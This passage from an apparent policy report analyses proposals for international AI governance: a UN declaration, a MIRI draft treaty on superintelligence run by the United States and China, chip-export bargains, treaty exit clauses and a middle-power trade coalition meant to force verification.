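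Other parts of the text may be more useful to outsiders. The signatories agreed to put evaluation results in a public repository, in a comparable form. A researcher in Freetown could then compare different testers' findings on the same model but could not check the raw data, whereas any member of the test-ban treaty can check raw seismic recordings. The shutdown promise covers models that are still in training or used only inside the company, where European testers have no clear rights. A whistleblower can also tell a government things that no company would disclose. An engineer in London could use a British channel fairly safely, but an engineer in California who used it would still face American law.

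The declaration was weaker than the September call partly because companies were signing it, whereas no company had to agree to the earlier text. Norway's prime minister gives up nothing by demanding mandatory testing of models that Norway does not make, but OpenAI would have had to submit its models to that testing.

### Britain's turn at the G20

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, Stanciuc reports. Britain takes over the presidency from the United States for 2027.

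The G20 has some advantages as a place to negotiate. Its members include the two AI leaders, the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. As chair, Britain can also offer expertise that most chairs lack, because its testers know the newest American models better than any other foreign government's do.

But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text on verification. The G20 also has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, and most of Africa would take part only through the African Union. Even membership may not guarantee participation. In November 2025 President Trump announced that South Africa, a member since the group began, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Florida.

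The G20 has created a supervisory body before, also under British leadership. At the London summit in April 2009, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board and gave large developing countries seats on it. The board has no treaty and cannot punish anyone, but its members agree to let others review their financial systems, and the United States has gone through those reviews. Similar peer review would be a modest start for AI. The US government would have to see some benefit in being reviewed, as it did in 2009, when US banks had just set off the financial crisis.

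### Do declarations lead anywhere?

Critics complain that these texts include no means of putting them into effect. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN in September but wanted "practical solutions". *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists these as licensing, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to the most dangerous kinds of development, and exclusion from the market for companies that fail basic safety requirements. Governments could adopt much of this without waiting for the UN, though a small country that shut out a large AI company might hurt itself more than the company.

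At a closed meeting in Ottawa in June, an adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. The adviser, whom BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes without naming, concluded that middle powers needed a coalition to get the leverage they lacked. Carney has since signed both the September call and the Paris Declaration.

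Defenders can answer that institutions usually begin as declarations. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the UN Panel, in a non-binding text called the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly settled the Panel's terms eleven months later, and the Panel published its first report in July 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency goes back to a speech President Eisenhower gave at the UN in December 1953, and it opened less than four years later.

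However, Eisenhower led the country with the most nuclear technology to share. The six governments that offered to monitor a halt to nuclear testing in 1985 lacked that advantage, and their offer failed. The Panel was created despite American objections because it needed nothing from American companies. An institution that verified anything about frontier AI would need a great deal from those companies, so the Panel's quick creation is weak evidence that such an institution would follow.

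Adding to what the UN already has would be easier. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue is due to meet only once more.

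Governments that want more than a discussion could use the review to widen the Panel's mandate. For example, a majority could pass a resolution allowing the Panel to receive incident reports from any state, or to ask developers for specific records and publish their answers. The United States could not veto the resolution. American companies could still refuse to provide records, but the Panel could name them in its next annual report.

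## Draft treaties led by the United States and China

American companies could ignore a question from a UN panel, but they would have to obey a treaty that their government had signed and written into law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed draft so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Their treaty would stop anyone from building such an AI, possibly for decades, and would put the United States and China in charge. They accept that neither government wants this yet.

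### What every signatory would accept

The draft limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No restriction |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Report the run first, get written approval, and use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

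The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The ban would therefore stop new large models in countries such as France and South Korea, as well as in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Each year, better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was the year before.

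The rules on chips start at a cluster equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Each government would have 120 days to find every larger cluster on its territory, move it to a declared site and register the chips' location, type and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

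Signatories could usually sell AI chips to one another, but selling the machines that make chips would require the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The Netherlands could not ship a lithography machine to South Korea if China objected. Taiwan would not sign the treaty, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material.

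Inspectors would continuously check how the declared chips were being used. For any training run above the lower limit, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. An Indonesian university that wanted to train a model in Javanese using 10<sup>23</sup> operations would have to give the inspectors supervised access to all its code and data, and either foreign government could refuse permission. An American company would also need a Chinese inspector's signature, but Indonesia would have no inspector at the American site.

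### A council of two

A technical body would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Executive Council would appoint the body's head, set the body's budget, decide policy and approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The council would act only by consensus, and either of its two members could veto the technical body's decisions.

Other countries might join the council later, but the draft sets no criteria for membership. Scher and colleagues expect the candidates to be states with great power or particular influence over AI development, and they leave the choice to negotiation. The council may also invite a government to its discussions and share the sensitive material it needs to take part. The Netherlands or Japan might bargain for a seat before signing, but Kenya has much less leverage to do so.

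Scher and colleagues give several reasons for keeping the council small. They want decision-making power to match "the underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They argue that the agreement's flexibility is "maximized by limiting the number of parties required to modify it". They also expect each of the two countries to insist on running its own checks, and think separate American and Chinese efforts would provide assurance "while sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy".

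The first reason is hard to dispute, but it supports giving the two leaders seats, not the only seats. The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. The head of the technical body can already tighten a limit at once in an emergency, and the change stands for thirty days before the council must approve it. A council of fifteen could vote in that time, and two rivals with vetoes might fail to agree.

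The draft's commentary compares the council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 35 members and no vetoes.

Access to information would be as concentrated as voting power. The technical body, which "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC", would give both countries every declaration, sensor reading and inspection result it had. Other signatories might learn which tests it had run on a new model and get a summary of the results. The body's head could release more if that might reduce the chance of human extinction.

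### What Brazil or Indonesia could do

The draft does give ordinary signatories one unusual source of evidence. It requires them to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. Suppose an engineer from a secret data centre in one of the leading countries fled to Brazil with photographs of undeclared chips. Brazil could then take these steps:

1. It notifies the accused government, which must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
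2. If the explanation is poor, Brazil asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The accused sits on the council and can refuse.
3. Brazil asks the council to find a violation. The accused can block that as well.
4. Brazil has no court or panel to appeal to. It could publish the evidence without naming the engineer, or hand it to the other leading power.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its most important rule. Under the convention, inspections go ahead by default and the accused state has no vote. Under the draft, an accused state that sits on the council can block an inspection by itself. This is a problem even for the United States and China. China, for example, could not get inspectors into a suspected site in Nevada without American consent, and would have to rely on its spies or threaten to leave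 the treaty.

If Brazil were the suspect, the United States and China could agree on an inspection, and inspectors would have access within 24 hours. Brazil could reject individual inspectors but could not stop the inspection. The council could then order Brazil to give up its chips, or could call for sanctions against it.

As a last resort, the draft also allows a signatory to sabotage, seize or bomb equipment to stop another state from developing superintelligence, and the other signatories promise not to retaliate. The commentary cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than an unstated one, and that writing the use of force into the treaty allows limits on it, such as a ban on annexing territory. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it could not condemn an American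 or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

The table applies the report's six questions to the draft.

| Question | Brazil or Indonesia | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the measurements? | One representative, like every signatory, in the division that classifies research | A veto over every technical rule |
| Who gets data and access? | Its own data and some summaries | All the data, and inspectors at training sites everywhere |
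| Who can start an inquiry? | May ask for one | Can approve one if both agree |
| Who judges? | No vote | Both, by consensus |
| Who imposes consequences? | May act alone, in theory even by force | Can order others to give up chips |
| Will the authority last? | No vote on amendments | Control the text and the budget |

The last row may matter most to a country that signs because it fears superintelligence. The United States and China could together amend the treaty to raise the limits or lift the ban, and the change would bind every signatory at once. Other signatories could recommend amendments, but the council "is not obligated to adopt" them. They could also attend a review conference every three years.

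A signatory that disliked the new terms could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. The same rule would also apply to the United States and China, but it is unclear who would enforce it against them.

### Changes that would cost little time

Several of these clauses could change without slowing urgent decisions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that AI agreements include ways to stop powerful states from shielding themselves, because states with Security Council vetoes have protected themselves and their allies from nuclear sanctions. The paper does not apply this recommendation to the superintelligence draft. Most of the changes below are this report's own inferences from older treaties.

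| Change | Where it comes from | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate quick technical changes from slower amendments | Scher and colleagues suggest it | None |
| Let all members vote on amendments | Inference from the Chemical Weapons Convention | Slows only major changes |
| Bar the accused from voting on its own inspection | The aim is in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*; the rule is an inference from the Chemical Weapons Convention | Faster |
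| Add elected regional seats | Inference from the IAEA and the OPCW | Hours, if votes have a deadline |
| Give all members the chip register and sensor readings | Inference from the test-ban treaty | None |
| Cap the share of inspectors from any one country | Inference from the worries about spying | Slower hiring at the start |
| Create an appeal panel | Inference; the chemical treaty allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice | None, if orders stand during the appeal |

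Elected seats would do harm if the council kept its consensus rule, because each new member would have a veto. They would work better if a majority could approve an inspection, but loosening the limits required the agreement of both leaders and most of the elected members. This would make cheating easier to investigate and prevent the two leaders from restarting the race by themselves.

The right to data would need limits. Training code and data are too sensitive to send to a hundred governments, and a list of the sites' exact locations would help anyone planning to bomb them. Serial numbers and chip counts are less dangerous to share and still useful. A customs officer in Malaysia who opened a suspicious crate could check the chips' serial numbers against the register and find out where the chips were supposed to be.

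An appeal panel could hear cases like the Indonesian university's. The university would obey the refusal during the appeal, so a mistaken refusal would delay it by a few weeks, and a dangerous run would not go ahead in the meantime. A third-country inspector at each site, who worked for neither the United States nor China, could tell the panel what happened there.

All of these changes would be politically difficult. The one that makes inspections fastest would also take away the United States' and China's power to keep inspectors out, a power the US Congress would not give up even for chemical weapons. The data and appeal rights probably have a better chance, since both countries could accept them without letting anyone new into their secret sites.

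### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield would give authority to a wider group of rich countries, perhaps without China. He describes four institutions that could build on one another: national rules for frontier AI, an international agency, a treaty on chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. The agency is often called an "IAEA for AI", and the treaty an "NPT for AI", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

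The agency would write safety standards, check that members followed them and help share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the network of government testing institutes. At first it might only compare what companies had promised with what they had published. Later it could monitor chips remotely and inspect randomly chosen racks in the largest data centres. Belfield expects this to take a long time, and notes that the IAEA did not adopt its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded.

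The chip treaty would give countries a reason to cooperate, because members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks this could work with few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making the chips. A country could not get around the export limits by stockpiling chips, since they go out of date within a few years.

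Smaller chip-making countries would have more influence under Belfield's proposal than under the superintelligence draft. What Brazil or Indonesia would gain depends on who runs the agency, and Belfield describes its tasks in much more detail than its voting rules. A published standard and an independent verdict would serve an importer better than an export licence that Washington can change overnight, but the importer would gain little if the chip makers also controlled the verdict.

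Belfield concedes that critics could call the arrangement unfair because it allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. He replies that export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that his treaty would at least show countries how to get the restrictions lifted. He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of rivalry, the export controls and fear of espionage. An agency of allies could not verify anything inside China, the second-largest AI power.

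### Who decides when the limits end

A treaty that pauses AI development also needs a way to decide when the pause is over. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the exit clauses of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None named specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most dealt instead with a single country leaving early.

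He recommends limits that last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and these conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

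The superintelligence draft, by contrast, has no end date. It suggests conditions for lifting the ban, such as a long record of success in making AI safe, but the council would decide.

An end date gives small states some bargaining power if an extension needs everyone's consent. Finke assumes that the first signatories are China and the members of NATO, so even Iceland could hold out for better terms, but Brazil and Indonesia, outside that group, could not. But he suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide for the rest if unanimous agreement looks unlikely, which would bring back something like the small council.

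Giving states leverage through an expiry date is dangerous, however. If one government refused to extend the treaty, the limits would lapse for everyone, including the small states that wanted them most. Companies that expected this could spend the treaty's last year preparing to race. If the limits instead stayed in place until states broadly agreed to loosen them, small states would have a say without that risk.

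### The two-tier bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how researchers have used this trade as a model for AI, in which access to the technology depends on good behaviour. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has.

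The superintelligence draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in that its ban on large training runs also applies to the United States and China. But those two countries would start the pause with the best models and could keep using and selling them, while latecomers could not train models as good. Signatories would have no right to use models they had not trained. They could buy chips for permitted purposes, but no article obliges the United States or China to supply chips or models.

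The nuclear bargain has a mixed record. The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology has largely held, as the IAEA has helped many developing countries use it in medicine, farming and power generation. The world's nuclear arsenals have also shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, though mainly because Washington and Moscow chose to cut them at the end of the Cold War. All five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. Finke notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

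The other members could once press for more by threatening to let the treaty lapse. It was due to run for 25 years, and in 1995 they agreed to make it permanent in return for several political commitments, including a test ban by 1996 and efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished negotiating the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone does not exist, and a dispute over it caused the treaty's 2015 review conference to fail. By then the treaty was permanent, so the non-nuclear states no longer had that leverage.

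In May 2026 the NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

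That deadlock is weak evidence about the bargain itself. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. But the disagreements extend beyond Iran, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The review conferences in the superintelligence draft follow the nuclear model, so its members could expect little more than a regular chance to complain.

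Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that governments built the nuclear regime because they deeply feared nuclear war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that the comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Government tests have since produced much better evidence of what AI can do, but no AI disaster has frightened governments as Hiroshima did.

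Defenders of a treaty led by two powers reply that no other kind can get started. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began that way. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how that prospect drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar argument, that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

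The United States and China would probably write the first draft of an AI treaty, but other states could still change the text before signing. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no disarmament article and no end date. The final treaty included both, after Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for the disarmament article and Italy, among others, pushed for a limited term. The disarmament article proved hard to enforce, but the end date gave non-nuclear states leverage in 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty.

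The United States and China also cannot make an AI treaty work alone. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first, and Brazil joined only in 1998, thirty years after it opened for signature. That would be too slow for an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would use sanctions where needed to bring in reluctant states, and would allow force only against a state trying to build superintelligence. Offering reluctant states elected seats and a right to data would probably be easier than using sanctions or force.

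## A coalition that uses trade to force verification

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China run a treaty and use sanctions, where needed, to bring other states into it. Under another plan, middle powers would sign first, then use trade penalties to push both countries into accepting verification. The plan is a sequel to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), in which the same researchers argue that no middle power can win a race to superintelligent AI or stop one by acting alone.

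They call the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For this to work, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rival. It must then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it.

### From signature to embargo

The agreement would work in stages:

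1. Governments sign, but the agreement takes effect only when members together have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its people.
2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and limit imports of those countries' AI services.
3. The agreement sets red lines for AI research and attaches a penalty to each. The penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
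4. All members impose each penalty together, so the target cannot answer by punishing one of them alone.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The penalties apply to dangerous research outside a verification framework, so a government can end them by joining one. The plan's example of such a framework comes from the limits and checks in Articles IV to IX of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* of that draft, the rules on disputes, force, amendments and withdrawal are in later articles. A coalition could therefore adopt the checks on chips and training without adopting the council of two. Its members would have to write their own rules on who judges and who votes, but they could do so before either superpower took part.

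As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive. The researchers hope for a tipping point at which either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining and leaving it isolated. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence serves a superpower's own interest once it considers losing control harmful enough. Trade penalties would add to the incentive, but only if they were large compared with what the government hoped to gain from superintelligence.

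The plan would give middle powers the authority to penalise a breach, which they lack almost everywhere else, but much less power to detect one. Until a superpower joins, the coalition would have no inspectors in that country's data centres and would have to judge a breach from satellite images, leaks and published models. Members would need to agree on how much evidence justifies an embargo, and a cautious government could always ask for more evidence.

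### Which half of the threshold is harder

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so members would need a combined output of about $25.3 trillion, a fifth of the total. The United Nations estimated the world's population at 8.09 billion in mid-2023, a fifth of which is 1.62 billion.

Suppose the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia signed. They produce roughly $37 trillion a year, about 30 percent of the world total, and would easily pass the GDP test. Adjusted for price differences between countries, their share falls to about 23 percent, which is still enough. But they have only about 760 million people. The table adds large developing countries to this group.

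| Members | Population | Share of the world | Enough people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich group alone | 0.76 billion | 9.4% | No |
| With Brazil | 0.97 billion | 12.0% | No |
| With Nigeria | 0.99 billion | 12.2% | No |
| With Indonesia | 1.04 billion | 12.9% | No |
| With Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia | 1.48 billion | 18.3% | No |
| With those three and Pakistan | 1.73 billion | 21.4% | Yes |
| With India and no one else | 2.20 billion | 27.2% | Yes |

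Population is the hardest condition for a coalition of rich democracies to meet. They need another 860 million people, and India is the only country besides China with that many. India could therefore demand a lot in return for joining, such as a permanent seat on the body that judges breaches or a share of the inspectors' jobs. It has held out for better terms before, in negotiations over the IAEA's board in 1956 and the nuclear test ban in 1996.

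The rule gives Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria much less leverage than India. If India joins, the agreement can take effect without any of them. If India stays out, the rich group needs all three and a fourth large country, so each has a strong bargaining position. Their best tactic would be to negotiate as a bloc before India decides. Small states such as Togo or Jamaica gain almost nothing from a rule based on population.

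Developing countries cannot meet the threshold by themselves either. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have about 27 percent of the world's people but produce only about 7 percent of its output, or roughly 14 percent after adjusting for price differences between countries. The coalition needs the European Union to meet the GDP test nearly as much as it needs India to meet the population test. Without the EU, the other five rich members and these four countries would produce only about 19 percent of world output.

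A threshold based on totals is harder to block than the test ban treaty's, which any one of 44 named states can hold up. It also lets a cautious government sign without immediately provoking a superpower, and delays the costs until the group has some influence. But some governments might sign because they expect the agreement never to take effect, and nobody would find out which ones until it did.

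The population rule also gives a country influence only until activation. A country that brought in 200 million people might then have one vote, or none on the committee that matters, so it would need to settle the voting rules before signing.

The threshold also doesn't count what a trade coalition most needs, the factories on which AI companies depend. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain could activate the agreement without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Their coalition would have plenty of customers but very few of those factories.

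### What members could withhold

*Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned industry analysis, gives the market shares in the first four rows below. These shares are best read as approximate.

| What the coalition could cut off | Main holders | Share | Weakness as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% | The light source comes from California |
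| Light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips | Japan | Over 90% | Others could learn to make them |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | 92% | Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 88% | An American company, Micron, also makes it |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | China | Most refined supply | A superpower already holds it |
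| Power and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | No single holder | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Customers | EU, India, Brazil | No single holder | Users lose the services |

Rich American allies control most of the chip industry's chokepoints, and China dominates several minerals that Deloitte lists among the points of friction in advanced chip production. Developing countries have less to withhold. Brazil, for example, has the world's second-largest known reserves of rare earths but mines very little of them, so a Brazilian export ban would put little pressure on other countries for years.

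Energy may become more useful as leverage. Chatham House says it could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, and points to the Gulf's cheap fossil fuels and to cold climates that make data centres easier to cool. A host government can also cut off a data centre's electricity, which works faster than refusing to sell a machine. But doing so would shut down an American company's investment, which could deter other companies from investing there.

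The largest group of countries can use access to its markets as leverage. Brookings notes that public authorities in the EU alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they stopped buying AI from non-members, American companies would lose very large customers. Chinese developers would lose less, since anyone can keep running a model whose weights they have already downloaded. Import limits would therefore hurt the United States more than China, which would confirm Washington's suspicion that AI rules are a way to hold it back.

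Some cutoffs would also take effect faster than others. If South Korea stopped selling memory, American chip designers would be affected within months. A ban on new lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, because chip factories would keep using the machines they had. Existing data centres would keep running in both cases. But world AI compute is growing so fast that a country that received no new chips for two years would have less than a tenth of the compute it would have had by keeping pace.

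### What the Dutch got for ASML

ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, looks like the best chokepoint a middle power could have, because no other company sells anything comparable to its most advanced machines. When the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an older type of machine to China, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that "the Americans need us too".

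Dylan tested that claim in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former senior officials from both governments. At first sight, the Dutch did quite well. The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022, before asking the Netherlands to follow. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but Dutch controls came only in June, and ASML still shipped machines to China until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 percent.

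According to the interviews, however, the governments had agreed the slow timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some licences after American officials learned how many machines were going to China. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over less advanced Dutch machines if they contained any American parts. It could also have used what one former official called a "pistol on the table", the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or software.

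Former US officials said they held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, builds its best machines under an American licence and relies on chips designed with American software. If the Dutch government cut off American customers, the United States could stop ASML from building any machines.

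Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace what the country supplies, would suffer more than the country from a cut-off, and cannot force the country to give in by escalating. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

The Dutch talks are an imperfect test of the coalition plan. The United States wanted the Netherlands to refuse a sale, and it has strong legal means of blocking sales but no equally direct way to make a Dutch company sell to an American one. The Netherlands also negotiated largely alone. If Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan had threatened to act with it, the United States would have faced far greater losses, and the five could have helped one another through the retaliation. The case does show that owning something indispensable helps only if the other side believes the owner would use it as leverage.

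### The Carnegie scenarios

Whether a chokepoint is worth having depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment published in October, examines how fast frontier models improve and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap ones.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
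|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| **Large gap** | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies develop AI that nobody else can easily copy, and the American lead over China grows quickly. Washington then has the motive and the means to keep the best models from foreigners, as it briefly did in June 2026. A country that supplies something essential has a better chance of keeping its access. The study finds that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

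This supports the coalition's interest in supply chains, but the Carnegie study recommends that middle powers use their leverage to stay connected to frontier AI, while the coalition would threaten to cut off supplies to stop the most dangerous research. South Korea, for example, cannot easily use its memory chips both to secure access to American models and to punish the Americans for building them.

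In the small-gap futures, where cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, restricting AI services from two countries achieves little, and dangerous research could take place in many more countries. Penalties aimed at superpowers would not address the research done elsewhere, though verification would matter even more.

Middle powers could also cooperate in gentler ways. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds that technology agreements between middle powers, including India, are increasing rapidly. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships built on what each country does well. Brookings likewise wants middle powers to pool computing and procurement, but warns against using their place in supply chains as leverage, since that would invite the confrontation they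 want to avoid. Such partnerships could prepare countries for a tougher agreement, but none would oblige a superpower to admit inspectors.

### Retaliation and defection

Brookings expects an American reaction even to its own mild proposal. Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships to discourage members. Plans for Noetra, Japan's main industrial AI project, include a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A licence condition could stall it without affecting the rest of the Japanese economy, so the threat would be easy to carry out.

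American courts have somewhat limited the government's options. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind President Trump's broadest tariffs does not authorise tariffs, as Appleton describes in *Reciprocal in Name Only*. But export licences and national security tariffs rest on other laws.

The target can choose which members to punish, even if they all act in unison to spread the retaliation, as the plan proposes. It can offer one member an exemption and double the pressure on another, so some members could lose much more than others. An agreement to share the costs would help only if richer members actually paid into a fund, for example to compensate Malaysia for lost American orders.

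Recent trade disputes suggest that such a coalition could unravel. ESCAP, the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, observed that many countries were or might be negotiating separate deals with the United States to avoid high tariffs, and that few besides Canada and China had used the World Trade Organization's legal process. When Malaysia and Cambodia signed such deals, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected their neighbours to come under pressure to follow quickly to avoid losing business. Each departure from a coalition would similarly make staying more expensive for the remaining members.

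One of the plan's designers has conceded that the first version does not deal with a good objection, which is that the United States could pressure each member separately. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These might keep members in, but they would also deter governments from joining. He put more weight on conviction, arguing that a government would be hard to tempt away if its leaders believed that even the best outcome of the race was an American superintelligence that left their state powerless.

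Few leaders have shown that kind of conviction so far. Those who signed the September call for control of frontier models wanted to "explore" an institution, a much weaker commitment than embargoing their largest trading partner. In the EU, sanctions also need the agreement of all 27 governments, so one government that changed its mind could block the next penalty.

Security is harder still, because the places that control the best chokepoints also rely on American protection. Japan and South Korea host American troops, most EU members rely on NATO, and Taiwan might not survive a Chinese attack without American help. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. The coalition plan does not offer South Korea a replacement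 for the American army, and a trade agreement probably couldn't.

For such a country, the Vassal's Wager may look more reasonable than its name suggests. The United Arab Emirates gave up on full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI, a choice Chatham House calls alignment from a position of strength. Forethought recommends that middle powers secure guaranteed access to American AI and keep enough economic and military leverage to protect themselves later. The coalition's designers would reply that a guarantee would offer little protection against a superintelligence. That may be true, but South Korea's government also has to deal with the threat from North Korea now.

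### How long the leverage lasts

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concedes that superpowers could probably replace foreign suppliers in "a handful of years". A threat to restrict trade gives them a reason to start doing so. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed, and South Korea responded by paying its own companies to produce more of them. Japan eased the restrictions in 2023, but by then its customers had learned not to rely on it. ORF Middle East similarly says China's sustained investment could get it around the ASML chokepoint.

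If the coalition's purpose is to gain time, losing its leverage after five years may be acceptable. Five years would be enough to negotiate a verification framework, and AI is progressing fast enough that a superpower might not be willing to wait that long. The leverage also need not last if the superpower joins before it runs out. But once the leverage is gone, the superpower would lose much less by leaving, so the inspectors would need some other protection.

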